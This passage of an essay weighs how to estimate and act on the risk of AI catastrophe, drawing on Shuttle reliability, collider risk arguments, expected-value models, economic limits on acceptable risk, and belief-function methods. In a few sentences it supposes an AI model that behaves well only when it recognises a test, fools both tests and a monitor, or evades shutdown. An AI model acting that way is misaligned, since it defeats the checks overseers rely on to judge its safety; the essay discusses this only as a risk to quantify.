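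NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle went wrong for a different reason. After *Challenger* broke up in 1986 and killed its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the official inquiry and asked how likely such a loss had seemed. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance at about one in 100 flights and managers at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

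The engineers had a reference class of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121, or about one in 25, had failed. Feynman thought that careful work might get the rate below one in 100, but not to one in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They also misread their own warnings. When hot gas eroded a third of the way through rubber seals that were not supposed to erode at all, officials described this as a safety factor of three.

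The Shuttle flew safely from 1988 until 2003, when *Columbia* was destroyed on its return to Earth (Big Think). NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the engineers' estimate of one in 100 per flight was right, and about one in a million if the managers' estimate was.

Bias can understate danger as well as exaggerate it. NASA's managers wanted to launch the Shuttle, and their estimate of the risk was a thousand times lower than the engineers'. An AI company that wants to release a model has a similar motive. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the AI case to *Challenger* and argues that the engineers had no large trials either, so their evidence differs from the evidence about AI only in degree. But the difference is large, because the engineers had thousands of rocket flights and a set of damaged seals to learn from, and the disaster they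 feared had happened to rockets many times before.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety estimate can also fail because of a mistake in the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument for it is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then:

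P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an expert report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks careful, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and thinks that if it is, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The reader should therefore put the risk at about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

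A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite studies in which hospital staff got between 1% and 2% of drug doses wrong, and another that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

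Particle colliders are the standard example. In 1999 physicists estimated that a new collider on Long Island had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of creating a kind of matter that could consume the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%, far larger than the risk they had calculated. They also relied on the fact that planets and stars had survived natural collisions, without allowing for the fact that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005 and got an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year, but by then the collider had been running for five years on the basis of a faulty argument. One physicist suggested in a talk that the risk from its larger successor near Geneva was below 10⁻⁴⁰,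 according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

The laboratory in the decision table could easily make this mistake. Suppose its engineers argue that *p*, the chance that the new system is uncontrollable, is 0.1%. On that figure, the laboratory should train now, because 0.1% is below the tie point of 0.66%. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the argument is seriously flawed, for example because the model behaved well only when it recognised a test, and that *p* would then be 20%. The combined figure is 0.095% plus 1%, or about 1.1%, so the laboratory should wait. With the other numbers unchanged, it should train now only if the chance of a flaw is below about 2.8%.

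A second argument helps if it could survive the failure of the first. Physicists argued that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate, and also that if they didn't, the damage would already be visible in dense stars. An AI developer might combine tests of the model with constant monitoring. If each had a 10% chance of failing, and they failed independently, both would fail only 1% of the time. But a model clever enough to fool the tests might also fool the monitor. This is the common-cause problem that Lewis and colleagues found in the reactor study, and it could raise the chance of both failing back towards 10%.

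Ord and colleagues were concerned with very low estimates, which doubt about the underlying argument can almost only raise. Such doubt can also lower high estimates. Someone whose argument gives a 95% chance of doom, but who sees an even chance that the argument is flawed and would say 5% if it were, should say 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a model can't be used to calculate the chance that it is wrong, so the formula always depends on a guess. They're right, but a rough guess may be enough to show that an assurance that the risk is one in a billion is worthless.

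### Whether a government can do without numbers

People usually defend rough probabilities by arguing that words are worse. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, about a thousand times higher than the figure they would call optimistic. They take this as evidence that people misread probabilities. But if Khan had only said "optimist", nobody would have known how much risk she was willing to accept. Their essay also recommends policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", which could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a billion to another.

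Numbers also let us hold forecasters to account, if the question is resolved soon enough. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February they were at 70%, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Todd could count his own failures in 2026 because he had written down percentages. Nobody will ever be able to check extinction forecasts this way, so accountability is mainly a reason to forecast earlier events, such as an AI evading shutdown. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that well-defined forecasts of AI milestones can be useful. They cite a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, which stood at 96% but required only good marks in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

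Defenders also argue that a government cannot avoid a probability by refusing to state one. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* puts it, there is no alternative to rough materials when "doing nothing" is simply one of the options. A laboratory that trains now and claims to follow expected value is acting as if *p* were below 0.66%, whatever it says in public. This is a good reply to anyone who treats inaction as neutral, but a decision shows at most whether the laboratory's *p* is above or below the tie point. Waiting, for example, is consistent with a *p* of 1% or 60%, and a laboratory that waits because it follows maximin has no implied probability. Having to choose also does not make a particular published figure, such as 10%, more accurate.

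One reader of the essay raised a problem for both sides. Officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk, but a p(doom) leaves unclear what anyone is assumed to do about the danger. Forecasters can estimate the risk from an asteroid on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. Even an accurate p(doom) is therefore a poor guide to policy on its own. The government would need at least two estimates, one with the policy and one without it.

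Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. Another reader asked how they can know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They could answer that comparing two risks is sometimes more reliable than estimating either one, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided about reactor designs. Someone can know that a second cooling pump makes a meltdown less likely without knowing how likely a meltdown is. But the commission allowed comparisons only where the two designs were similar enough and the data good enough. Restricting AI and leaving it alone lead to very different worlds, so a claim about which is more dangerous needs its own evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor leave that argument to a later essay.

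Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. In a footnote, they decline to discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because it is high estimates that are being used to restrict people's freedom. This is a sensible principle about coercion. Officials should have to justify a ban, and a ban on publishing a model's weights would harm researchers and small companies who have done nothing wrong.

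The principle that the government must justify what it imposes on people doesn't work as a way to weigh evidence. A burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, so either side can win by default if it gets to choose who must prove what. It can't make a low estimate more likely to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor examine only the biases that raise estimates, so they can show that some estimates may be inflated, but not that estimates are too high on balance. The principle also assumes that only the government is imposing something on people. If a company trains a system that might kill its neighbours, they bear a risk they never agreed to and could fairly ask the company for proof that the system is safe. The strongest version of the precautionary principle gives them that right.

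A fairer rule would require more evidence for more severe restrictions. Requiring a company to report dangerous test results imposes little burden and would be worth doing at almost any plausible *p*, so a government could justify it without settling whether the risk is 0.4% or 3%. A ban on training would impose a far larger burden, and those two estimates fall on opposite sides of the laboratory's tie point.

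## From a probability to a decision by expected value

A laboratory that has an estimate of *p*, however uncertain, still has to use it to make a decision. Researchers on existential risk usually multiply *p* by what is at stake and compare expected values.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians who work on AI safety, although he did not know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he wrote that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, that would surely be worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million (0.1% of the world's population of just over eight billion).

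The figure of eight million lives is right only if he means a cut of 0.1 percentage points. Cutting a 3% risk by a thousandth of its value would save about 250,000 expected lives. The eight million figure also assumes that the institute succeeds. If it has a 1% chance of achieving the cut, its expected contribution is about 80,000 lives, which would still be a remarkable return for a small institute.

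### Why multiply

Insurers multiply probability by loss because they face similar losses thousands of times, so their average loss ends up close to the expected loss. Human extinction can happen only once, so the case for multiplying here depends instead on coherence arguments. These try to show that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility has inconsistent preferences, even in a one-off choice.

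The best-known version comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. They assumed that a rational person's preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness**: she can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity**: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Otherwise she might pay a little for each swap, go round in a circle and end up with what she started with, but poorer.
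- **Independence**: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- **Continuity**: no outcome is so bad that she would refuse even the smallest chance of it, whatever she could gain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences among gambles satisfy certain consistency axioms chooses as if she had given every outcome a number, its utility, and picked the option with the highest expected utility. Savage extended the result to cases where the probabilities are her own degrees of belief.

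The theorem assumes less than Gowers's calculation, which also takes value to rise in proportion to the number of lives saved. The theorem leaves people free to choose their utilities, so someone could consistently prefer saving one million people for certain to a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving eight billion. Critics can also reject one of the theorem's conditions. A person who thinks no benefit could justify any risk of extinction violates continuity, and many people who give extra weight to the worst case violate independence. They may not mind, since no one is likely to exploit their preferences through a series of trades about extinction. The coherence arguments are a good reason to look for inconsistencies in a policy, but they cannot show whether a laboratory should train or wait.

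### Maxipok and Ord's priorities

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated that the future could contain at least 10¹⁶ human lives, assuming a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. With so much at stake, he thought altruists could usually follow a simpler rule he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

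In the decision table, the choice under maxipok depends on what the losses represent. If −1,000 is extinction and −400 is a disaster from which humanity recovers, training now carries a risk *p* of existential catastrophe and waiting carries none. Under maxipok, the laboratory should then wait whenever *p* is above zero, as it would under maximin. If both losses are existential catastrophes, the two options are equally likely to end in one, so maxipok does not determine a choice.

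Maxipok can also conflict with the expected value it is supposed to approximate. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes a case in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the chance of this from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasted. If survival without this government is worth 100, going without it has an expected value of 99, while choosing it gives a certain 95. Under maxipok, people should choose the government, even though this lowers expected value by 4.

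The rule would be safe if almost every possible future were either excellent or nearly worthless, because only survival would then matter. Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. This reply is persuasive, and it matters for AI because a government might prevent extinction by giving one company or country lasting control of the technology.

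In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk from AI over the next century at about 100,000 times the risk from asteroids and comets, but he does not conclude that AI should get 100,000 times the money. He also considers how much an extra dollar would reduce each risk and how many people already work on it. He gives priority to risks that are soon (they could arrive early), sudden (they could leave little time to respond) and sharp (they could come without smaller disasters as a warning). He thinks humanity should first bring existential risk down to a low level and keep it there. People could then take a long time to decide what future they want, which has the advantage of postponing irreversible decisions.

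### The forecasts and the decision table

Applying the 2022 tournament's median estimates to the decision table gives opposite recommendations:

| Value of *p* | Train now | Wait a year | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | +6.2 | +4.5 | Train now |
| 0.66% (break-even) | +3.3 | +3.3 | Either |
| 3% (AI experts) | −20.3 | −6.2 | Wait |

This is only an illustration, since the forecasters were not estimating this laboratory's *p*.

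If the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, a laboratory that waits loses 1.7 units of expected value, much less than the 14.1 it loses by training now if the experts' 3% is right. Suppose its managers think there is an 85% chance that the superforecasters are right and a 15% chance that the experts are. Their combined estimate is about 0.77%, so they should wait, even though they think the lower figure is much more likely. They should train now only if they think the experts have less than about an 11% chance of being right. Someone who goes by expected value can therefore be cautious without a precautionary rule.

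### Waiting in order to learn

A planner deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam can postpone the flooding but can't reverse it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that this gives her an extra reason to wait if she expects to learn more about the valley's value. They called the extra benefit of waiting a quasi-option value. It exists even if she isn't risk-averse, and she will miss it if she only compares today's average estimates.

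The original decision table leaves out this benefit, because the laboratory that waits goes ahead a year later whatever it has learned. If the year's research would instead show for certain whether the system is controllable, and the laboratory could then abandon the project for a value of 0, waiting would be worth 6 × (1 − *p*). At *p* = 3%, that is +5.8 instead of −6.2. The break-even probability falls from 0.66% to 0.40%, so even at the superforecasters' 0.38%, training now is worth less than 0.2 units more than waiting.

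Economists have applied similar reasoning to AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that society may do best to delay adopting a transformative technology if some of the harm is irreversible. But delay has irreversible effects too, since patients may die in the meantime and a rival may take a permanent lead. Training may be easier to undo than it looks, because developers can delete a model unless it has escaped or someone has stolen a copy. By this argument, the better choice is whichever keeps more options open, and the laboratory has to work out which one that is.

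A related question is how much the laboratory should pay for information before it chooses. Suppose it has only the original two options, *p* is 3%, and a perfect test could reveal immediately whether the system is controllable. Without the test, it should wait, for an expected value of −6.18. With the test, it trains now if the system is controllable and waits if it isn't:

0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × (−400) = −2.30

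The test is worth the difference, about 3.9 units, all of which comes from the 97% of cases in which the laboratory learns that it does not have to wait. The test would be worth more if the laboratory were also prepared to abandon the project. Its best choice without the test would then be to abandon the project, for a value of 0. With the test it could expect 9.7 units, so the test would be worth 9.7 units.

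Real tests are imperfect. Suppose one never raises a false alarm but misses 10% of uncontrollable systems. A pass lowers *p* from 3% to about 0.3%, so the laboratory can train, and the test is worth about 2.1 units. If the test misses 25%, a pass lowers *p* only to about 0.77%. The laboratory should still wait, as it would have without the test, so the test is worth nothing. The test has value only if its miss rate is below about 22%. Even very good safety tests are worth nothing to a company that has already committed itself to a launch date, because the results can't change its decision.

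Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models a series of weaker tests. The initial risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values, from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work has cut the remaining risk by a fifth, the developers run another test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% risk therefore passes four times out of five. Such a test can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Testing still improves the expected result, because the developers can launch early after a run of passes and hold back after repeated failures. Bostrom concludes that developers should plan how to respond to the evidence rather than fix a launch date in advance.

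### Economic models of an acceptable risk

The decision table's values are invented, but economists have tried to derive such values from how people weigh money against death. Jones asks how long society should use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year if each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He starts from the fact that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which makes a year of life worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. In his model, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 10% gain then equals the 1% risk in value.

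How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in these models measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a coefficient of 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make it 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, the total value of consumption has an upper limit. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% cumulative risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all, even with log utility.

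In a second model, all the danger comes at once when society adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| What the AI provides | Risk aversion 1.01 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% and half the normal death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

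With risk aversion of 2 or 3, better medicine justifies accepting much more risk than unlimited wealth does. Longer lives don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and people can compare them directly with the lives at risk. On these assumptions, the argument for fast AI development is therefore much stronger when it is based on cures than on growth, but it then depends on the untested claim that AI would double life expectancy.

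Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter limit on acceptable risk. They compare never developing AI that can do all human work with developing it and facing an immediate risk of extinction. In the April 2026 version, their preferred assumptions are that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, that the discount rate is 3% and that risk aversion is 1.5. On those assumptions, society should go ahead only if the risk is below 0.28%, so even the superforecasters' 0.38% would be too high. With log utility, the limit rises to about 45%.

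The low limit comes largely from how they value life. Their published results fit a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With Jones's figure and nothing else changed, the limit would be about 16%. People who drive to work or take dangerous jobs for higher pay do not behave as if a year of life were worth 400 years of consumption, so 0.28% is probably much too low for the risk individuals would accept. But people may reasonably be more averse to the death of everyone than to their own. Jones admits that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population as equally bad, which many people would reject.

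If society is going to build the AI anyway, it can still spend money to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. In his main case, the risk is 1% over the next decade, half of it is avoidable, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the avoidable part. If benefits to future generations are ignored, the best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years.

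Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of output, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. Spending nothing was best when the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In the main case, assuming a risk of 0.1% instead of 1% would bring the best amount to zero. A tenfold disagreement about *p* can therefore determine whether a government should fund one of its largest programmes or spend nothing. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the risk either, so these results support serious spending more strongly than they support any particular amount.

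Bostrom's 2026 paper shows that the result of an expected-value calculation depends heavily on whose benefits it counts. He considers only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would raise their expected lifespan as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the risk would have to be below 33%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease.

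He doesn't conclude that developers should launch at 97%, because waiting may reduce the risk. In most of his cases, the best delay is between zero and ten years. It is short when safety research is very fast, because developers soon have what they need, and when it is very slow, because they gain little by waiting. He expects the fastest progress just after a capable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore often favours developing it quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it.

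Gowers's method gives a rough way to weigh the deaths during a delay against the reduction in extinction risk. By Bostrom's count, about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of humanity. If a successful superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay would save more living people than it lost only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would have saved only a tenth of them, a cut of 0.075 points would be enough. Counting future generations would lower the required cut much further. Bostrom notes that his earlier work, which did count them, could justify very long delays. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that choosing the best date overall would require considerations that he left out.

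### Tiny probabilities and unlimited losses

Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives illustrates a familiar problem with expected value. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. Even if you think the chance that he is honest is one in a trillion, he can raise the promised reward until its expected value exceeds that of your wallet. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough prize, or of avoiding a large enough loss, outweighs any ordinary benefit.

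In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection to existential-risk research. They argue that if extinction is unfathomably bad because it prevents all future lives, avoiding it would always have to be everyone's top priority. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an eternity in heaven outweighs every earthly sacrifice.

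The usual reply is that the published probabilities of AI catastrophe are not tiny. People routinely buy insurance against losses less likely than either of the tournament's medians. This reply defends the decision table well, since no probability below 0.66% justifies waiting there. It does not defend a charity that claims to lower the risk by one in a trillion, and it assumes the estimates are not badly inflated. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a 1% chance of billions of deaths would justify drastic policies even without counting future generations, which is why they insist on good evidence for the 1%.

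Another reply is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. But if a thousand laboratories each added a one-in-100,000 risk of extinction, each could ignore its own risk, although together they would create a risk of about 1%.

It may be better to put an upper limit on value. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which a hundred billion people live free and happy lives on an unspoiled Earth, and suggests that most people would not accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. A limit on value explains this refusal and defeats the mugger, because larger promises eventually stop adding value. But the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that anyone who avoids fanaticism and has transitive preferences must accept an awkward consequence. They must sometimes turn down a prize that is larger by any amount because the chance of winning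 it is very slightly lower.

Fanaticism can justify building AI at almost any risk, which critics overlook if they associate unlimited value only with people who want to stop AI. In Jones's model, if there is no limit to the good that consumption can do, unlimited wealth is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and prefers a version with a limit.

The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in 2009 while studying climate change, and called it the dismal theorem. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so they must assign probabilities to extreme warming that fall slowly as the warming gets worse. Weitzman combined this "fat tail" with a common economic assumption, that losing the last of one's consumption is infinitely bad. The expected loss is then infinite, and society should apparently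 give up almost everything today to reduce it.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units, a 0.5% chance of losing 2,000, a 0.25% chance of losing 4,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 10 units to the expected loss, so the total grows without end. If each probability were a third of the one before instead of half, the total would be only 30 units. Whether the expected loss is finite therefore depends on the probabilities of disasters far larger than any that people have observed.

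William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The expected loss is finite if the probabilities fall quickly enough or if there is a limit to how bad a catastrophe can be. Weitzman agreed that an analyst could impose a limit but warned that the answer might then depend mainly on the limit she chose. In the decision table, no loss exceeds 1,000, so the theorem doesn't apply, but Weitzman's warning does. If the loss from an uncontrollable system were infinite, both options would have an expected value of minus infinity at any *p* above zero, and the laboratory could not rank them.

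### How much future there is to lose

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that existential risk is high, and concludes that reducing it is then less valuable than Bostrom thought. *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) starts with a simple model in which every century is equally valuable and equally dangerous. If the risk of extinction is 20% in each century, humanity can expect four more centuries, and removing all the risk from this century raises that to five. If the risk is 1%, the expected number rises from 99 to 100. The gain is one expected century in both cases, because the risk returns in the next century.

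Thorstad also objects to Bostrom's billion-year future. The risk of extinction over the whole billion years can fall by a millionth of a percentage point only if humanity ends up with at least a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long. This requires an average risk of no more than about two in a million per century, but Ord put this century's risk at one in six. Someone who multiplies a small cut in this century's risk by 10¹⁶ lives assumes that later centuries will be almost perfectly safe.

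Many existential-risk researchers assume that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which wiser institutions, settlements in space or a well-behaved superintelligence will keep the risk low. If the risk is 20% this century and one in 10,000 in every later century, making this century safe adds about 2,000 expected centuries, compared with one if the risk stayed at 20%. Thorstad asks for evidence that the risk will fall that far and stay there, and nobody has any. His criticism is a good reason to distrust the astronomical totals, but it doesn't show that the time-of-perils view is false.

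The case for reducing AI risk doesn't depend on those totals. Gowers counts only people now alive, and so does Jones in his main estimate of what to spend. Jones notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also defend large spending on ordinary cost-benefit grounds, without giving weight to future generations. A government can therefore accept all of Thorstad's criticism and still conclude that a 1% chance of killing its citizens deserves much of its attention. It would have less reason to accept large sacrifices for a tiny reduction in risk.

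### Gains and losses for different people

A sum of expected values also hides who gains and who loses, and Jasanoff would ask about that before looking at the total. Economists often answer that a policy is worthwhile if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. That answer fails for extinction because no one would be left to compensate, just as no one would be left to collect insurance.

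A more promising method is to give extra weight to people who are badly off, but this does not necessarily favour waiting. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, so giving them priority makes his best launch dates earlier. Jones similarly finds that people with low consumption should be more willing to gamble. Both results depend on the poor receiving a fair share of the benefits. If a few shareholders kept most of the gains, the poor would face the same chance of death for much less in return. Restrictions on AI also hurt some people and companies, such as those that benefit from open models in Narayanan and Kapoor's example.

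In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom argues that Bostrom's calculation leaves out consent. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess, and very sick people might answer differently, but it is a fair challenge to a model that measures people's welfare in years of healthy life and takes little account of what they want. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

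No procedure exists for holding such a vote. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or company executives will probably make the decision instead, and that they may be unusually willing to take existential risks. Such a person could use log utility and accept a 45% chance of extinction, while most of the people whose lives she was risking would want a far lower limit.

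## Methods that quantify evidence and ignorance separately

An adviser may put the chance of catastrophe at 25% when a president or chief executive is deciding whether to launch a powerful AI system. From that figure alone, the decision-maker can't tell whether the adviser has studied plenty of evidence and found it mostly reassuring, or has hardly any evidence. One group of methods preserves this information by giving evidence and ignorance separate numbers. Another replaces the single probability with a range. A third, robust decision making, is used to find policies that do tolerably well whatever the probability turns out to be.

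### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an AI catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. He uses mathematics that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

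Lohn explains it with a six-sided die. A player has seen three of the sides, one with a star and two blank, and wants to know about rolling a star:

- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for a star. One side in six certainly has one, so Belief is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against a star. Two sides are certainly blank, so Plausibility is 4/6.
- **Probability** is the player's estimate of how often a star will come up. One of the three sides she has seen has a star, so 1/3 is reasonable.

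The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, the share of the die she hasn't seen. If she saw every side, all three numbers would be the same.

Lohn writes an expert's opinion as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty in catastrophe, N is certainty in no catastrophe, I is ignorance, and the three add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. He calculates the probability as C/(C+N), so the adviser's 25% fits both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. An adviser with the first triplet has complete evidence, three-quarters of it reassuring, while an adviser with the second knows almost nothing, so her Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7%.

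Lohn also shows that the sceptical and concerned forecasters of 2023, whose first estimates were 0.1% and 25%, could in principle have had the same Belief. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] give those probabilities. The groups would then agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it. Lohn doubts this, because the concerned group's written reasons included a positive argument for danger, but nobody had asked either group to estimate its own ignorance.

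The formula C/(C+N) is the weakest part of the proposal because it assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportion as the known evidence. That is reasonable for a die with half its sides visible, but in the adviser's second triplet only 0.4% of the evidence is known, and the formula assumes that the other 99.6% would divide the same way. Splitting the ignorance evenly would instead give a probability of about 50%. So would a conversion that the computer scientist Judea Pearl prefers in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), if the analyst starts from even odds. The formula also turns [0.001, 0, 0.999], which represents slight evidence for a claim and none against it, into a probability of 100%.

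The choice of conversion can decide what the laboratory in the decision table does. Suppose its experts report [0.0001, 0.0999, 0.9]. Lohn's formula gives 0.1%, which is below the break-even point of 0.66%, so the laboratory should train now. Splitting the 0.9 evenly gives about 45%, so it should wait. The triplet shows that the experts know little, but the laboratory still has to decide how to treat that uncertainty.

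### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% confident in catastrophe and another is 20% confident. Before combining these estimates, an analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or confidence in safety.

With either interpretation, the analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. If the remainders are ignorance, every product supports catastrophe except the one in which both experts are ignorant, 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so the combined Belief is 0.32, higher than either expert's own. If the remainders are confidence in safety, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert supports catastrophe and the other safety.

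Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief is 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance.

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Confidence in safety | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Confidence in safety | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

A medical example from the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh shows why someone might prefer Yager's rule. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and assigns 1% to a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also assigns 1% to a tumour. Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow. Yager's rule assigns almost all the belief to ignorance, which better describes two doctors who contradict each other. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxes and says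 that none is always best.

The difference between the two interpretations grows with the number of experts. If ten experts each say 20%, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of about 89% if the remaining 80% represents ignorance, and about one in a million if it represents confidence in safety. An analyst who has only the ten percentages cannot tell which interpretation is right. This is a good reason to ask Lohn's extra questions and not to apply the rules to existing surveys, which didn't include them.

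Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. AI experts often share sources, so a combined Belief of 0.32 may count one argument twice. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. When the two experts assign 15% and 20% to Belief and the rest to ignorance, this method gives a combined Belief of about 0.17.

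### Pearl's criticism

Lohn admits that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable". He says the main purpose is to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately. In support, he quotes Pearl, a frequent critic of the method, as agreeing that it offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In his next sentence, however, Pearl objects that the available ways of turning this evidence into sensible decisions can't use that richness, and that simpler methods rival them. Lohn's quotation supports his claim about communication but leaves out the objection that matters most to someone who has to act.

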